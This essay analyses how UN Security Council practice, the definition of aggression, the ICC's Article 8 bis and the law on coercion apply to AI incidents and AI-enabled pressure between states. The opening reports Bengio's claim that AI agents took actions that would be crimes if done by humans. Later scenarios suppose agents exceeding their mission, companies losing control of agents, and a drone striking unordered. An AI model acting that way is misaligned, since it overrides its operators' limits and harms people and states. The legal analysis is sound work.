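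Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, focused on such agents. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he told ambassadors, as Stanciuc reports. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger as marketing, but said independent experts had validated the behaviour. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he called the threat one that no member of the Council "can contain alone", and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Without a common definition, each government and company decides for itself what to report.

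Two company heads supported at least part of this. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for systems to report and classify incidents quickly, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the risks were serious enough to concern the Council as well as economics and technology ministries. Companies have a stake in such rules, since common standards would also bind their competitors.

Kratsios said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", using President Trump's preferred name for AI (Anews, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). He saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and told other governments to legislate for their own people. He supported international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance. He was objecting to a new regulator, which a Council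 finding about one dangerous incident would not create. Even so, it is difficult to imagine Washington accepting such a finding about an American company.

China called for stronger regulation, emergency response and closer cross-border cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, also criticised exclusive technology "small circles" that force countries to choose sides and serve one power's dominance, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports. Countries could cooperate in this way through the General Assembly or directly with each other, without giving the Council any new role, so China's call does not imply that it would let the Council judge Chinese developers.

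Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected to the Council as a forum for AI, arguing that Western states dominate it and might use it to impose rules that protect their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that he wanted specialised UN forums to handle the subject, with AI-assisted computer attacks going to the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity. He added that governments already decide nationally how to keep AI under human control. Russia and the United States distrust each other's motives, but both would leave the main controls to individual states.

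Britain's position was closer to France's. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the meeting that governments "cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government to protect our people", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He asked for rigorous testing, more openness from companies and better defences, and promised to work towards a single set of global principles. He said Britain would make AI central to its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

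On 24 November Latvia, an elected member, chaired an open debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. Guterres said the Council had "a special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising international peace, Xinhua reports. However, he pointed to the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel for common safety baselines and methods of verifying risk. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said state responsibility was among the foundations that remain valid despite new technology, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. State responsibility does remain valid for military AI, but it leaves a large gap when a private company's agent acts on its own. India, which spoke from outside the Council, was most concerned about terrorists and other non-state groups.

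Elected members, including South Korea, Latvia and Slovenia, have supplied much of the initiative on AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025, the last day of its term, with the support of Denmark, Greece and France. Elected members' two-year terms make this work hard to sustain, and a member that chairs a debate cannot make the others agree on a decision.

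The Center on International Cooperation believes the debates matter even without a decision. As states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, the General Assembly and UN reports, they may gradually create customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. This is plausible for human control over weapons, which has wide support, but much less so for international oversight of AI developers, which the leading AI power has rejected before the Council two years in a row.

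### What happens when a state complains

Governments often write to the Council about cyber incidents, but they do so cautiously. Security Council Report found that few of these letters invoke Article 39. In the examples it examined, no state described an incident as a use of force or an armed attack, and states have generally not asked for a meeting about the specific incident. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over what it called a "heavy cyberattack", but it only informed the Council and did not ask it to act. Albanese's disclosure fits the same pattern, since he made it to reporters.

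In February 2020, Georgia wrote to the Council about a cyberattack on its government, courts and media, and members discussed it behind closed doors under "any other business". Estonia, Britain and the United States then told the press that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. The Council took no formal action. Lebanon got a formal emergency meeting in September 2024, after exploding communication devices killed and injured people across the country in a conflict already on the Council's agenda. The Council would probably treat an incident in which an AI agent only copied files as it treated the attack on Georgia.

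The Council is also poorly equipped to judge such a case. Between 2016 and 2025 it held 23 thematic meetings on technology, nearly two-thirds of them informal. In its only statement devoted to the subject, which Switzerland drafted in 2024, the Council promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. Some members wanted the Secretary-General to follow this with regular analysis, but did not get it. In 2021, Estonia gave up on a statement about cybersecurity after members disagreed over how to describe international law and whether the Council would interfere with the General Assembly's work.

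Security Council Report recommends an informal expert group on technology and a guide to wording that members have already accepted. The Center on International Cooperation prefers regular briefings on AI and wants existing expert bodies to monitor violations that involve technology. It suggests starting with the use of AI in conflict prevention and peacekeeping, where it expects less resistance than on military AI. These steps would help members understand an incident sooner, but a permanent member could still veto a finding about a company based in its own country.

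Agreement is more likely on misuse by terrorists. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already deals with non-state groups that seek such weapons, so the Council could spell out how the resolution applies to AI without claiming a new kind of power. Members still argue over wording, even on terrorism. In September 2026 they were due to adopt their first presidential statement on the subject in five years, after reportedly tense talks about how to refer to new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

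### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have meanwhile begun to deal with AI incidents directly with each other. Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council's meeting. The US government then announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

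The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement as "narrow". Such a channel can let one government warn the other, or ask whether an attack was deliberate, before either retaliates. That is useful when an agent's break-in could look like an operation by the other side. But a channel provides no way to decide whether an incident is a threat or to bind other countries. A scheduled exchange would also show little about whether a government would tell its main rival that a company at home had lost control of an AI system.

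Australia has no part in this channel. It could instead use the UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents, for which 121 states had named officials by January 2026. Despite its doubts about the Council's role, Russia recommended the directory to Lebanon in 2024 to establish what had happened and avoid escalation. If an agent has opened some files, a call to the right official in Washington would probably achieve more than a letter to the Council, but it would not help much if the US government did not want to investigate the company.

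## Would a definition of aggression cover AI attacks?

The definitions of aggression that states have agreed on cover a government using AI to do what armies do, such as bombing a city. They may cover a cyber operation if it kills people or causes serious physical damage. They do not cover training a dangerous model, because they all require armed force.

### The arguments for and against defining aggression

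Governments argued for half a century over whether to define aggression. Most of the arguments were already familiar by 1952, when the UN Secretary-General collected them in *Question of defining aggression*.

Supporters of a definition wanted it to deter attackers and bind the bodies that judged them. Nicolas Politis, the Greek diplomat who presented the best-known draft in 1933, argued that a definition would warn governments which acts to avoid and leave an international body less room to excuse an aggressor for political reasons. Spain's Salvador de Madariaga added that governments dislike judging one another and avoid it when they can, so he wanted the facts to settle the matter more or less automatically.

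Opponents of a definition took their slogan from Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, who told the House of Commons in November 1927 that it would be "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post for the guilty". Eight days earlier he had said that it was "easier to recognise wars of aggression than to define them", according to Hansard (1927), the record of British parliamentary debates. A definition could trap a country that a hostile neighbour had provoked into firing first. An Italian delegate to the League of Nations thought that any state bent on war could arrange such a provocation, even with unskilled diplomats. The hostile neighbour could also use the definition as a guide to keep its own acts just outside it.

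Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer, doubted that a definition would deter anyone. He thought that a government planning a major war cares about whether it will win, and that a definition would at most lead it to change its methods to look innocent at home. He also worried that a strict definition would oblige everyone to label small or accidental uses of force as aggression. The League had sometimes avoided naming an aggressor in the hope of ending the fighting sooner, and a binding definition would have made this harder.

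Jean Spiropoulos of Greece went further, arguing that nobody could define aggression because governments recognise it by a "natural" notion based on their own feelings. Mexico's delegate, Castañeda, replied that governments do not all have the same feelings. He admitted that any rule produces some unjust results, but thought decisions would be arbitrary without one. His reply is good, but it assumes that governments will follow the rule.

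### The 1933 convention

On 3 July 1933 the Soviet Union and seven other countries signed the *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (1933) in London, and Finland joined later. It defines the aggressor as the first state to do any of five things: declare war on another state, invade it, attack its territory, ships or aircraft, blockade its coasts or ports, or support armed bands that have invaded it. Article 3 rules out every political, military or economic excuse. An annex gives examples of such excuses, including a revolution in the other country, a boycott and a border incident.

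This strict rule did not deter the Soviet Union, which had promoted it. By the end of 1941 Soviet troops had entered six of the eight other member countries: Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Iran.

The convention was more useful to the League's members when they had to judge an attack. The Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939, claiming Finland had provoked it at the border. The League's Assembly cited the convention's annex, under which border incidents did not justify an attack. The League expelled the Soviet Union two weeks after the invasion, but the war continued until March 1940.

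But the League had also condemned Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935, even though Italy had never signed the convention. The judges can recognize flagrant aggression without a definition, and a definition may not help them much when the case is unclear. For example, when Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco region in the 1930s, each claimed to be defending its own territory. They had never agreed on a border, so nobody could say who had crossed it first.

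### The lists of 1945

The Philippines proposed one of the lists that the San Francisco committee rejected in 1945. It would have named as an aggressor any nation that set up agencies in another country to spread subversive propaganda. Today a government could use AI to run such a campaign from abroad without an agency in the target country, so the clause might not apply.

Bolivia's list included any "intervention in another State's internal or foreign affairs". This would cover the AI campaign, but arguably also a foreign minister's speech supporting an opposition party. Bolivia also wanted collective measures to follow as soon as the Council had named an aggressor. Paul-Boncour, the committee's rapporteur, thought a list would also tend to make Council members take the acts it left out less seriously.

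The Soviet Union proposed a list again in 1950, the year the Korean War began. The General Assembly passed the proposal to the International Law Commission, whose members instead drafted a general formula. It covered any threat or use of force by one state against another, "whatever the weapons employed", except in self-defence or on the decision or recommendation of a UN body. The members then rejected the draft by seven votes to three, some because they opposed any definition and others because they thought this one incomplete. Governments needed four special committees and more than twenty years to agree on a text, as Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression*, a note for the UN's library of international law.

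### Resolution 3314, article by article

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), which the Assembly adopted without a vote as part of Resolution 3314, has eight articles.

Article 1 defines aggression as "the use of armed force by a State" against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. A company or terrorist group acting alone therefore cannot commit aggression under this definition. Wilmshurst notes that the drafters took most of this wording from the Charter's ban on force but left out the threat of force.

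Under Article 2, the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter is initial ("prima facie") evidence of aggression. The Security Council may still decide that the circumstances do not justify a finding of aggression, for example because the acts or their consequences were not grave enough. Under the 1933 convention, by contrast, the state that acted first was considered the aggressor.

Article 3 lists seven kinds of act:

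- invasion, occupation or annexation by force
- bombardment, or the use of "any weapons" against another state's territory
- a blockade of ports or coasts
- an attack on another state's armed forces or its marine and air fleets
- the use of troops in a host country in breach of the agreement that let them in
- allowing another state to use one's territory for aggression against a third
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to carry out attacks as grave as the other acts, or substantial involvement in this

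The item on armed bands was among the hardest to agree on. Earlier proposals covered organising and supporting such groups, but the drafters narrowed this to "sending" them. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that merely supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, though it may break other rules. By the same reasoning, a government that gives a militia AI targeting software would probably not be committing an armed attack.

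Under Article 4, the list is not exhaustive, and the Security Council may find other acts to be aggression. Under Article 5, nothing can justify aggression, a war of aggression is a crime, and states may not recognise conquests. Articles 6 and 7 leave the Charter's rules on lawful force unchanged and protect the right of peoples under colonial rule to struggle for independence. Article 8 requires readers to interpret these provisions together.

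The supporters of a definition got their list, but the Council remained free to decide, as the opponents wanted. It can excuse a listed act under Article 2 and condemn an unlisted one under Article 4. The Assembly had no power to bind the Council, so it only recommended that the Council take account of the definition "as appropriate". The definition still guides the Council's discretion a little, since a member that wants to excuse an invasion has to explain why a listed act should not count. But the Council does not have to discuss aggression, and it usually speaks of a threat instead.

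Wilmshurst wrote in 2008 that the Security Council had rarely, if ever, used the definition as a guide. Other UN bodies have used it. The International Court of Justice treated the clause on armed bands as customary law, although the legal status of the rest is controversial. In March 2022, after Russia had vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council, the General Assembly cited the definition in a resolution that deplored Russia's aggression against Ukraine. The resolution passed by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly could not impose sanctions.

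### The crime of aggression

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals rather than states. When governments adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, they made aggression one of the Court's four crimes but postponed defining it (Coalition for the International Criminal Court, *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*). In 2010, in Kampala, Uganda, they agreed on a definition, which became Article 8 bis of the statute.

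Article 8 bis keeps the core of Resolution 3314, including the requirement of armed force by a state and the seven kinds of act, and adds two limits. First, the act must be a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale. This excludes minor border clashes and probably cases whose legality is seriously in doubt, such as some interventions to stop atrocities. Second, only a person who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime. This excludes ordinary soldiers and, in nearly every case, the engineers who build an AI system.

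The states at Kampala did not copy the clause that allows the Security Council to add acts to the list. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes the ICC's list closed, but judges must interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, so they are unlikely to extend the list far.

The Council can refer a case of aggression to the Court, even one that involves states outside the treaty. Without a referral, the prosecutor must check whether the Council has found an act of aggression. If the Council makes no finding within six months, the prosecutor can proceed with the approval of the Court's pre-trial judges. The Council can still suspend the case for a year at a time. A Council finding does not bind the judges when they decide whether somebody is guilty.

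The ICC has no jurisdiction over aggression by the United States, China or Russia unless the UN Security Council refers the case, and each can veto a referral. ICC members can also stay outside the aggression rules. *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and Canada* (Trahan, 2025) describes the rules as so restrictive that the ICC has been unable to investigate or prosecute the crime anywhere. Trahan campaigns for reform, but the record supports her on this point.

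In July 2025 the ICC's members met in New York to consider giving the Court the same jurisdiction over aggression as over its other crimes. They agreed only to a review lasting several years, under the resolution *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025). According to the American Society of International Law, 49 of the 125 members had ratified the Kampala amendments, and some states wanted to keep the 2010 compromise as it was. Trahan's organisation, the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression, blames France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan for blocking progress in its *Outcome of the Special Session*. A further meeting is due in 2027 and a special session in 2029, so a prosecution over an AI attack is a remote prospect.

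### When does a cyber operation count as armed force?

Neither Resolution 3314 nor Article 8 bis mentions computers. To decide whether a cyber operation amounts to force, lawyers usually compare its "scale and effects" with those of a conventional attack. The International Court of Justice used this phrase in the Nicaragua case to separate armed attacks, which are "the most grave" uses of force, from lesser incidents such as a border clash. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, adapts the test to computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, the manual treats an operation as a use of force if its effects are "analogous" to those of a conventional attack. Under this test, hackers who open the gates of a dam and flood a town have used force, just as if they had bombed the dam.

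The test is much harder to apply when an operation does serious harm without breaking anything. *Self defence*, part of an online legal guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, counts an operation as an armed attack beyond doubt only if it seriously injures or kills a number of people or does significant damage to property. Most states believe that only such grave uses of force give the victim a right of self-defence, but the United States argues that any illegal use of force does.

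Governments also disagree about the lower threshold at which a cyber operation becomes a use of force. Australia compares such operations with conventional military ones, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*. The United States has focused since 2012 on death, injury and significant destruction. In 2019 France said that an operation without physical effects might also qualify, depending on factors such as who was behind it, how deep the intrusion went and what it targeted. The Netherlands would not rule out an operation with very serious economic effects. Cuba objected in 2017 to equating the malicious use of computers with an armed attack, because it feared that stronger states would use this to justify military retaliation.

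These positions concern force and self-defence, and the test does not define aggression. But the General Assembly described aggression as the "most serious and dangerous form" of illegal force, so a cyber operation below the threshold for force can hardly be aggression.

### An AI operation that shuts down hospitals

CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, a hypothetical case for lawyers, describes a ransomware attack on public hospitals that make up 30% of a country's hospitals. Doctors cannot open patients' records, including test results for a highly infectious disease. Suppose a foreign government's AI agents carried out this attack.

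Whether it was armed force would depend largely on what happened to the patients. Most governments would probably accept the comparison with a bomb if life-support machines failed and dozens of people died, but most would not if the hospitals only postponed operations. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England in 2017. Britain blamed North Korea but did not claim to have suffered an armed attack.

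Many cases would fall between these two, because delayed treatment kills people indirectly. In 2020 a ransomware attack closed the emergency department of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after an ambulance took her to another city instead. German prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death. A country whose hospitals were offline for weeks might see its death rate rise without being able to identify any patient the attack had killed.

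AI makes little difference to the legal test, which depends on an attack's effect, but it could increase the scale of an attack by allowing the attacker to hit every hospital at once. It could also make a leader's guilt harder to prove. Under Article 8 bis, the prosecutor must show that the accused knew the facts that made the use of force unlawful. A minister who told AI agents to disrupt government networks may not have known that they would choose hospitals. A court might well acquit the minister for that reason, though the state would still be responsible.

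If criminals used the agents for their own profit, or a company lost control of them, the attack would not be aggression under either text, however many people died.

### An autonomous weapon that strikes without orders

Suppose an armed drone that picks its own targets crosses a border and destroys an army post, although nobody ordered the attack. The effects are those of an ordinary air strike, so the scale-and-effects test is easy to apply, and Article 3 covers the use of any weapons against another state's territory. The state whose forces deployed the drone could hardly deny responsibility for the attack.

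It is less clear whether aggression requires intent. Spiropoulos thought that a state which struck first without aggressive intent was not an aggressor. The General Assembly did not include this condition in the 1974 definition, but Article 2 allows the Council to consider "other relevant circumstances", and a malfunction is surely one. Under the 1933 convention, an accident of this kind, which worried Fitzmaurice, would probably have made the drone's owner the aggressor as soon as the drone fired.

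In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died, and neither government treated the incident as an act of war. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint inquiry, but India held its own and dismissed three air force officers. India's explanation that the launch was an accident would have been much harder to accept if the missile had killed a hundred people.

A state that blames a malfunction in an autonomous weapon also controls the logs that could prove it, so a government could order a strike and then blame the software. Chamberlain's dilemma therefore applies here too. If the Council excuses malfunctions, attackers will know what to claim, but if it never excuses them, it may brand a government an aggressor for a genuine accident.

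A leader would not normally be guilty under Article 8 bis, because they would not have planned or started the attack. A single strike also might not be a manifest violation. The answer would be different for a leader who deployed the weapon knowing that it would strike across the border.

### A large training run abroad

Finally, suppose a company in another country is training a model that foreign governments consider dangerous. Nobody has used armed force, and nothing has happened outside the company's data centre, so the project does not meet the definition in Article 1 of Resolution 3314 or match any act listed in Article 3. The Security Council could try to add it under Article 4, but the articles have to be read together, so any new kind of aggression would presumably also have to involve armed force.

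Article 8 bis includes the "preparation" of aggression, but the crime is complete only if a state commits the act of aggression. Training a model for use in an attack might therefore count as preparation, but it would not be enough if the attack never took place.

Those who fear human extinction from advanced AI, as MIRI does, could argue for stretching the definition of aggression. Lawyers already look at the effects of a cyber operation rather than the means. Losing control of advanced AI could have worse effects than any invasion, and once that happened it would be too late to name an aggressor.

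The weakness of this argument is that the scale-and-effects test compares the harm from an operation with the harm from a conventional attack, but the harm from a training run is only a forecast. Aggression is also an act by one state against another. A developer who loses control of a model endangers their own country too, which may be reckless but is not an attack on another state.

Governments have never agreed to treat even a nuclear weapons programme as aggression in itself. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted the limits, by treaty or otherwise. Supporters of a wider definition could answer that an AI system, unlike a bomb, might act on its own. That is probably their best argument, but it is a better reason for a separate rule on AI development than for calling development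 armed force.

States have considered widening the term before. The 1952 UN report discussed "economic" and "ideological" aggression, but the General Assembly's 1974 definition covered only armed force. Article 5 of that definition allows no justification for aggression. If the term were widened to cover AI projects, a government accused of aggression could not defend its project by pointing to safety measures, and its rivals might claim a right to respond with force.

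The benefit would be small, because the Security Council gains the same powers by calling a project a threat to the peace, as it did with South Africa's acquisition of arms. A government that announced it would use its finished model to attack a neighbour might also breach the Charter's ban on threats of force, although the 1974 definition of aggression does not cover threats.

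## When does pressure exerted with AI count as coercion?

A state coerces another when it forces a choice that the other has the right to make freely. Threatening to attack a country's power grid with AI unless it leaves an alliance would certainly qualify, while refusing to sell it AI chips probably would not. Many cases fall between these two, and governments have never agreed on how much pressure counts as coercion.

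A government can use AI to do a lot of harm to another country without armed force, for example by flooding an election campaign with fake recordings or switching off models that the country's ministries rely on. These acts would not be aggression under Resolution 3314, but they might be coercion, in which case the injured state may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break its own obligations to the other state, such as imposing tariffs above an agreed limit. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force.

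### Economic pressure and the ban on force

At San Francisco in 1945, Brazil proposed that the Charter's ban on force also cover economic measures. A committee rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 2, and most lawyers have since taken the ban to apply only to armed force.

The argument resumed in the 1960s, when many newly independent states wanted "force" to include economic pressure and Western governments refused. They compromised by dealing with economic pressure under a separate rule against intervention in other states' affairs. The Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970, forbids states to use "economic, political or any other type of measures to coerce another State" into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. The Declaration does not define "coerce", which probably helped it to pass, since Western governments opposed other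 resolutions that treated economic pressure as unlawful intervention.

Governments made a similar compromise in 1969 over the law of treaties. They agreed that a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted the same rule for economic pressure but had to settle for a declaration condemning such pressure. A government that signed an AI agreement only because a rival had threatened its chip supply would therefore probably be bound by it.

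### The test in the Nicaragua case

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set out the modern test in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986. Intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The Court called coercion the "very essence" of unlawful intervention but did not define it. *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) finds that later judgments and scholarship had not supplied a definition.

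The Court found that American support for the contra rebels was unlawful intervention. Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid, cut its imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and, in May 1985, banned all trade with Nicaragua. The Court held, without giving reasons, that none of this breached the rule against intervention.

The ICJ still found the trade ban illegal, by twelve votes to three, because it breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The Court explained that a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. A country worried about losing its supply of AI chips would therefore be better protected by a trade treaty than by the general rule against coercion.

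### Changing a choice or taking it away

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic argues that "coercion" covers two things. In the first, which he calls extortion, one state makes a demand of another and threatens harm if the other refuses. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia and its allies cut transport and trade links with Qatar and presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Qatar refused, but Milanovic thinks such pressure can be coercion even when it fails, since otherwise the law would give less protection to countries that resist.

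In the second form, control, one state deprives another of the ability to make a decision for itself. If hackers secretly change the vote count in a foreign election, their government has made no demand, and the victim may not know that anything has happened. Milanovic makes a strong case for including this form. Many governments already cite election hacking as an example of unlawful intervention, and the ICJ condemned support for the contras without looking for an accompanying demand.

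Official statements on cyber operations describe coercion in two ways. The Netherlands defines it as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily, and Germany asks whether the state's will has been "manifestly bent". Australia and New Zealand emphasise the loss of control over sovereign functions. Britain's attorney general took a similar view in 2022 and added that a disruptive operation may be coercive even if nobody can say what it forced the victim to do. Canada's definition covers both. Most states have not published a position.

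The second form raises a problem about intent. Suppose a government sends AI agents to spy on a foreign military network, and they spread to the election commission's computers and disrupt a vote. The country has lost control of its election, but nobody meant that to happen. For New Zealand this would not be coercion, although it would sometimes infer intent from the effects. Other lawyers would look only at the effects, partly because a government can easily claim that its software went wrong. But without a requirement of intent, even pollution that drifts across a border could count as coercion. Requiring intent seems the better choice, and the victim could still complain that the operation violated its sovereignty. (Britain, which does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace, would have more trouble making that complaint.)

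Lawyers also disagree about how serious the harm must be. On the narrowest view, only force and a few acts that states have specifically condemned, such as arming rebels, are coercive. A wider view adds any harm that already violates the victim's rights, for example under a trade treaty. Milanovic would also include harm that is lawful in itself, if it is severe enough. He compares this to blackmail, where revealing a secret and asking for money may each be legal, but combining the two is a crime. Refusing to sell AI chips is usually lawful, so it could normally be coercion only on this widest view.

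### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has gone further than the UN in turning the idea of coercion into a procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law in December 2021, while China was blocking Lithuanian goods because Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, has been in force since 27 December 2023.

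Under Article 2, economic coercion exists where a foreign government "applies or threatens to apply" a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must also interfere with a legitimate sovereign choice. The officials and governments that apply this definition have to consider:

- how intense, lasting and broad the measure is, and how much pressure it causes
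- whether the foreign government has a pattern of such interference
- how far the measure intrudes on the sovereignty of the EU or a member state
- whether the government has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised
- whether it first made a serious attempt to settle the matter by negotiation or in court

The definition depends mostly on purpose, and the criteria leave much room for judgement. For example, the regulation sets no minimum amount of lost trade.

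The finding and the response are separate decisions.

| Stage | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of the facts | Commission | 4 months |
| Finding of coercion | Council of the EU, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Assessment of whether a response is needed | Commission | 6 months |
| Response | Commission, after a committee of member states has voted | Takes effect within 3 months |

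In the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the member states, a qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. After a finding of coercion, the Commission must ask the foreign government to stop and must give it a chance to negotiate. The process would last about fifteen months if every stage took its full normal time. The Commission can skip the final warning where necessary to protect the EU's interests.

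Possible responses include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment, banking and intellectual property. The EU can therefore respond to pressure on its car industry with measures against foreign software companies. The response must not exceed the injury. It may break the EU's trade obligations only if the coercion was illegal under international law, so the disputed general rule still matters.

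### Why the EU has never used it

The EU had never used the instrument by November 2026, according to *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина* (Denar, 2026), a Macedonian news report that cites Politico. In January the European Parliament had called for its use when President Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. An annexation threat is not a trade measure, but Trump had also threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him. The Commission chose to negotiate, and Trump softened his position. Supporters of the instrument can argue that its existence helped, but there is no way to tell.

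The definition of coercion does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue that the EU already has the instrument it needs against coercion but struggles to get member states to agree to use it. Schaupp's paper for the Global Trade Policy Observatory, *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, traces the difficulty to the vote on the finding of coercion. The finding imposes no economic cost on the foreign government, but ministers know that retaliation may follow and vote with that in mind.

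GTPO collected 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. In every case, too few countries were directly targeted or most exposed to pass a finding on their own. The largest group had seven members, and twelve EU countries did not appear in the data. The victims would therefore always have needed support from governments that had suffered less or not at all. Whether those governments would have refused is unknown, since the Council has never made a finding.

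GTPO would let the Commission make the finding, as the Commission's original 2021 proposal did, and leave more political control over the response. This would protect the factual question from some of the bargaining. But a public finding of coercion is an accusation against a foreign government, which may retaliate before the EU has imposed any measures, so it is reasonable for ministers to consider the consequences at the first vote.

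In October 2026, France and Germany asked for a faster instrument, aimed mainly at China. Under their proposal, Denar reports, the Commission could start countermeasures unless a qualified majority of member states blocked them, so governments that stayed neutral would no longer help to prevent action. The Commission planned to present a formal proposal on 9 December. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, warned against one option, extending an existing EU regulation designed to enforce World Trade Organization rulings.

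### Fake recordings before an election

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording circulated in which the opposition politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It was apparently made with AI. His party came second. Nobody has established who made the recording or whether it changed the result.

If a foreign government had made it, this would not be extortion, because there was no demand. It is harder to say whether it took away Slovakia's control over its election, since people voted freely and officials counted the votes correctly. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, an entry in its legal guide, excludes mere persuasion and propaganda from coercion, and also requires intent and a causal link to the state's affairs. Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, argues instead that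 disinformation campaigns intended to manipulate a population's views are coercive.

Wheatley is right that lies can interfere with a free choice, but his test could cover almost any dishonest foreign broadcast. A narrower test would count lies about how to vote as coercion, but not lies about whom to vote for. Thousands of AI-generated calls that send people to the wrong polling station stop them from voting, much as an attack on the voting machines would. Voters who hear a fake recording of a candidate can still reject it. This test would exclude some very damaging deceptions, especially those released too late to correct, but judges could apply it without working out why people voted as they did.

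The EU's instrument would not normally help here, because a disinformation campaign is not a measure affecting trade or investment.

### Cutting a country off from chips or models

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, changing the terms several times. The aim has been to slow China's progress in chips and AI rather than to offer access in exchange for a particular policy, so the restrictions are a poor example of extortion. China could argue that they take away its control over its own technological development, but it can still build chips and models with what it has. If refusing to supply a technology counted as coercion, any country with a unique product could be guilty of it by keeping that product at home. China has a more promising complaint under trade law, and has called the restrictions a breach of World Trade Organization rules.

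The case would be different if Washington threatened to withhold chips unless the EU repealed its AI law. That threat would fit the EU's definition almost exactly, since it would use a trade measure to seek a particular act and interfere with a sovereign choice. Under the general rule, much would depend on how badly Europe needed the chips.

Models can create a more immediate dependence than chips because a supplier can, within minutes, switch off a model it runs on its own computers, whereas chips keep working after delivery. A threat to do this might be trivial for a country with several suppliers and severe for one whose tax office and hospitals use a single foreign model. Purpose also matters. The US order that suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, for example, was not an attempt to extract a concession from other governments. A company that cut off a country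 on its own initiative would not breach the rule either, because the rule binds only states.

### Threatening a rival with a stronger AI

A government that tells its neighbour to give up a border province or lose its power grid to an AI attack is threatening force, at least if the attack would cause serious physical damage. The UN Charter bans such threats, and few would dispute that they are coercive.

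Milanovic argues that a bluff is coercive if the victim reasonably believes it, because the pressure on the victim's decision is the same as if the government could carry out the threat. With AI, the victim would often have to guess whether the threat was real. Satellites can photograph tanks on a border, but nobody outside a laboratory can easily check what its unreleased models can do.

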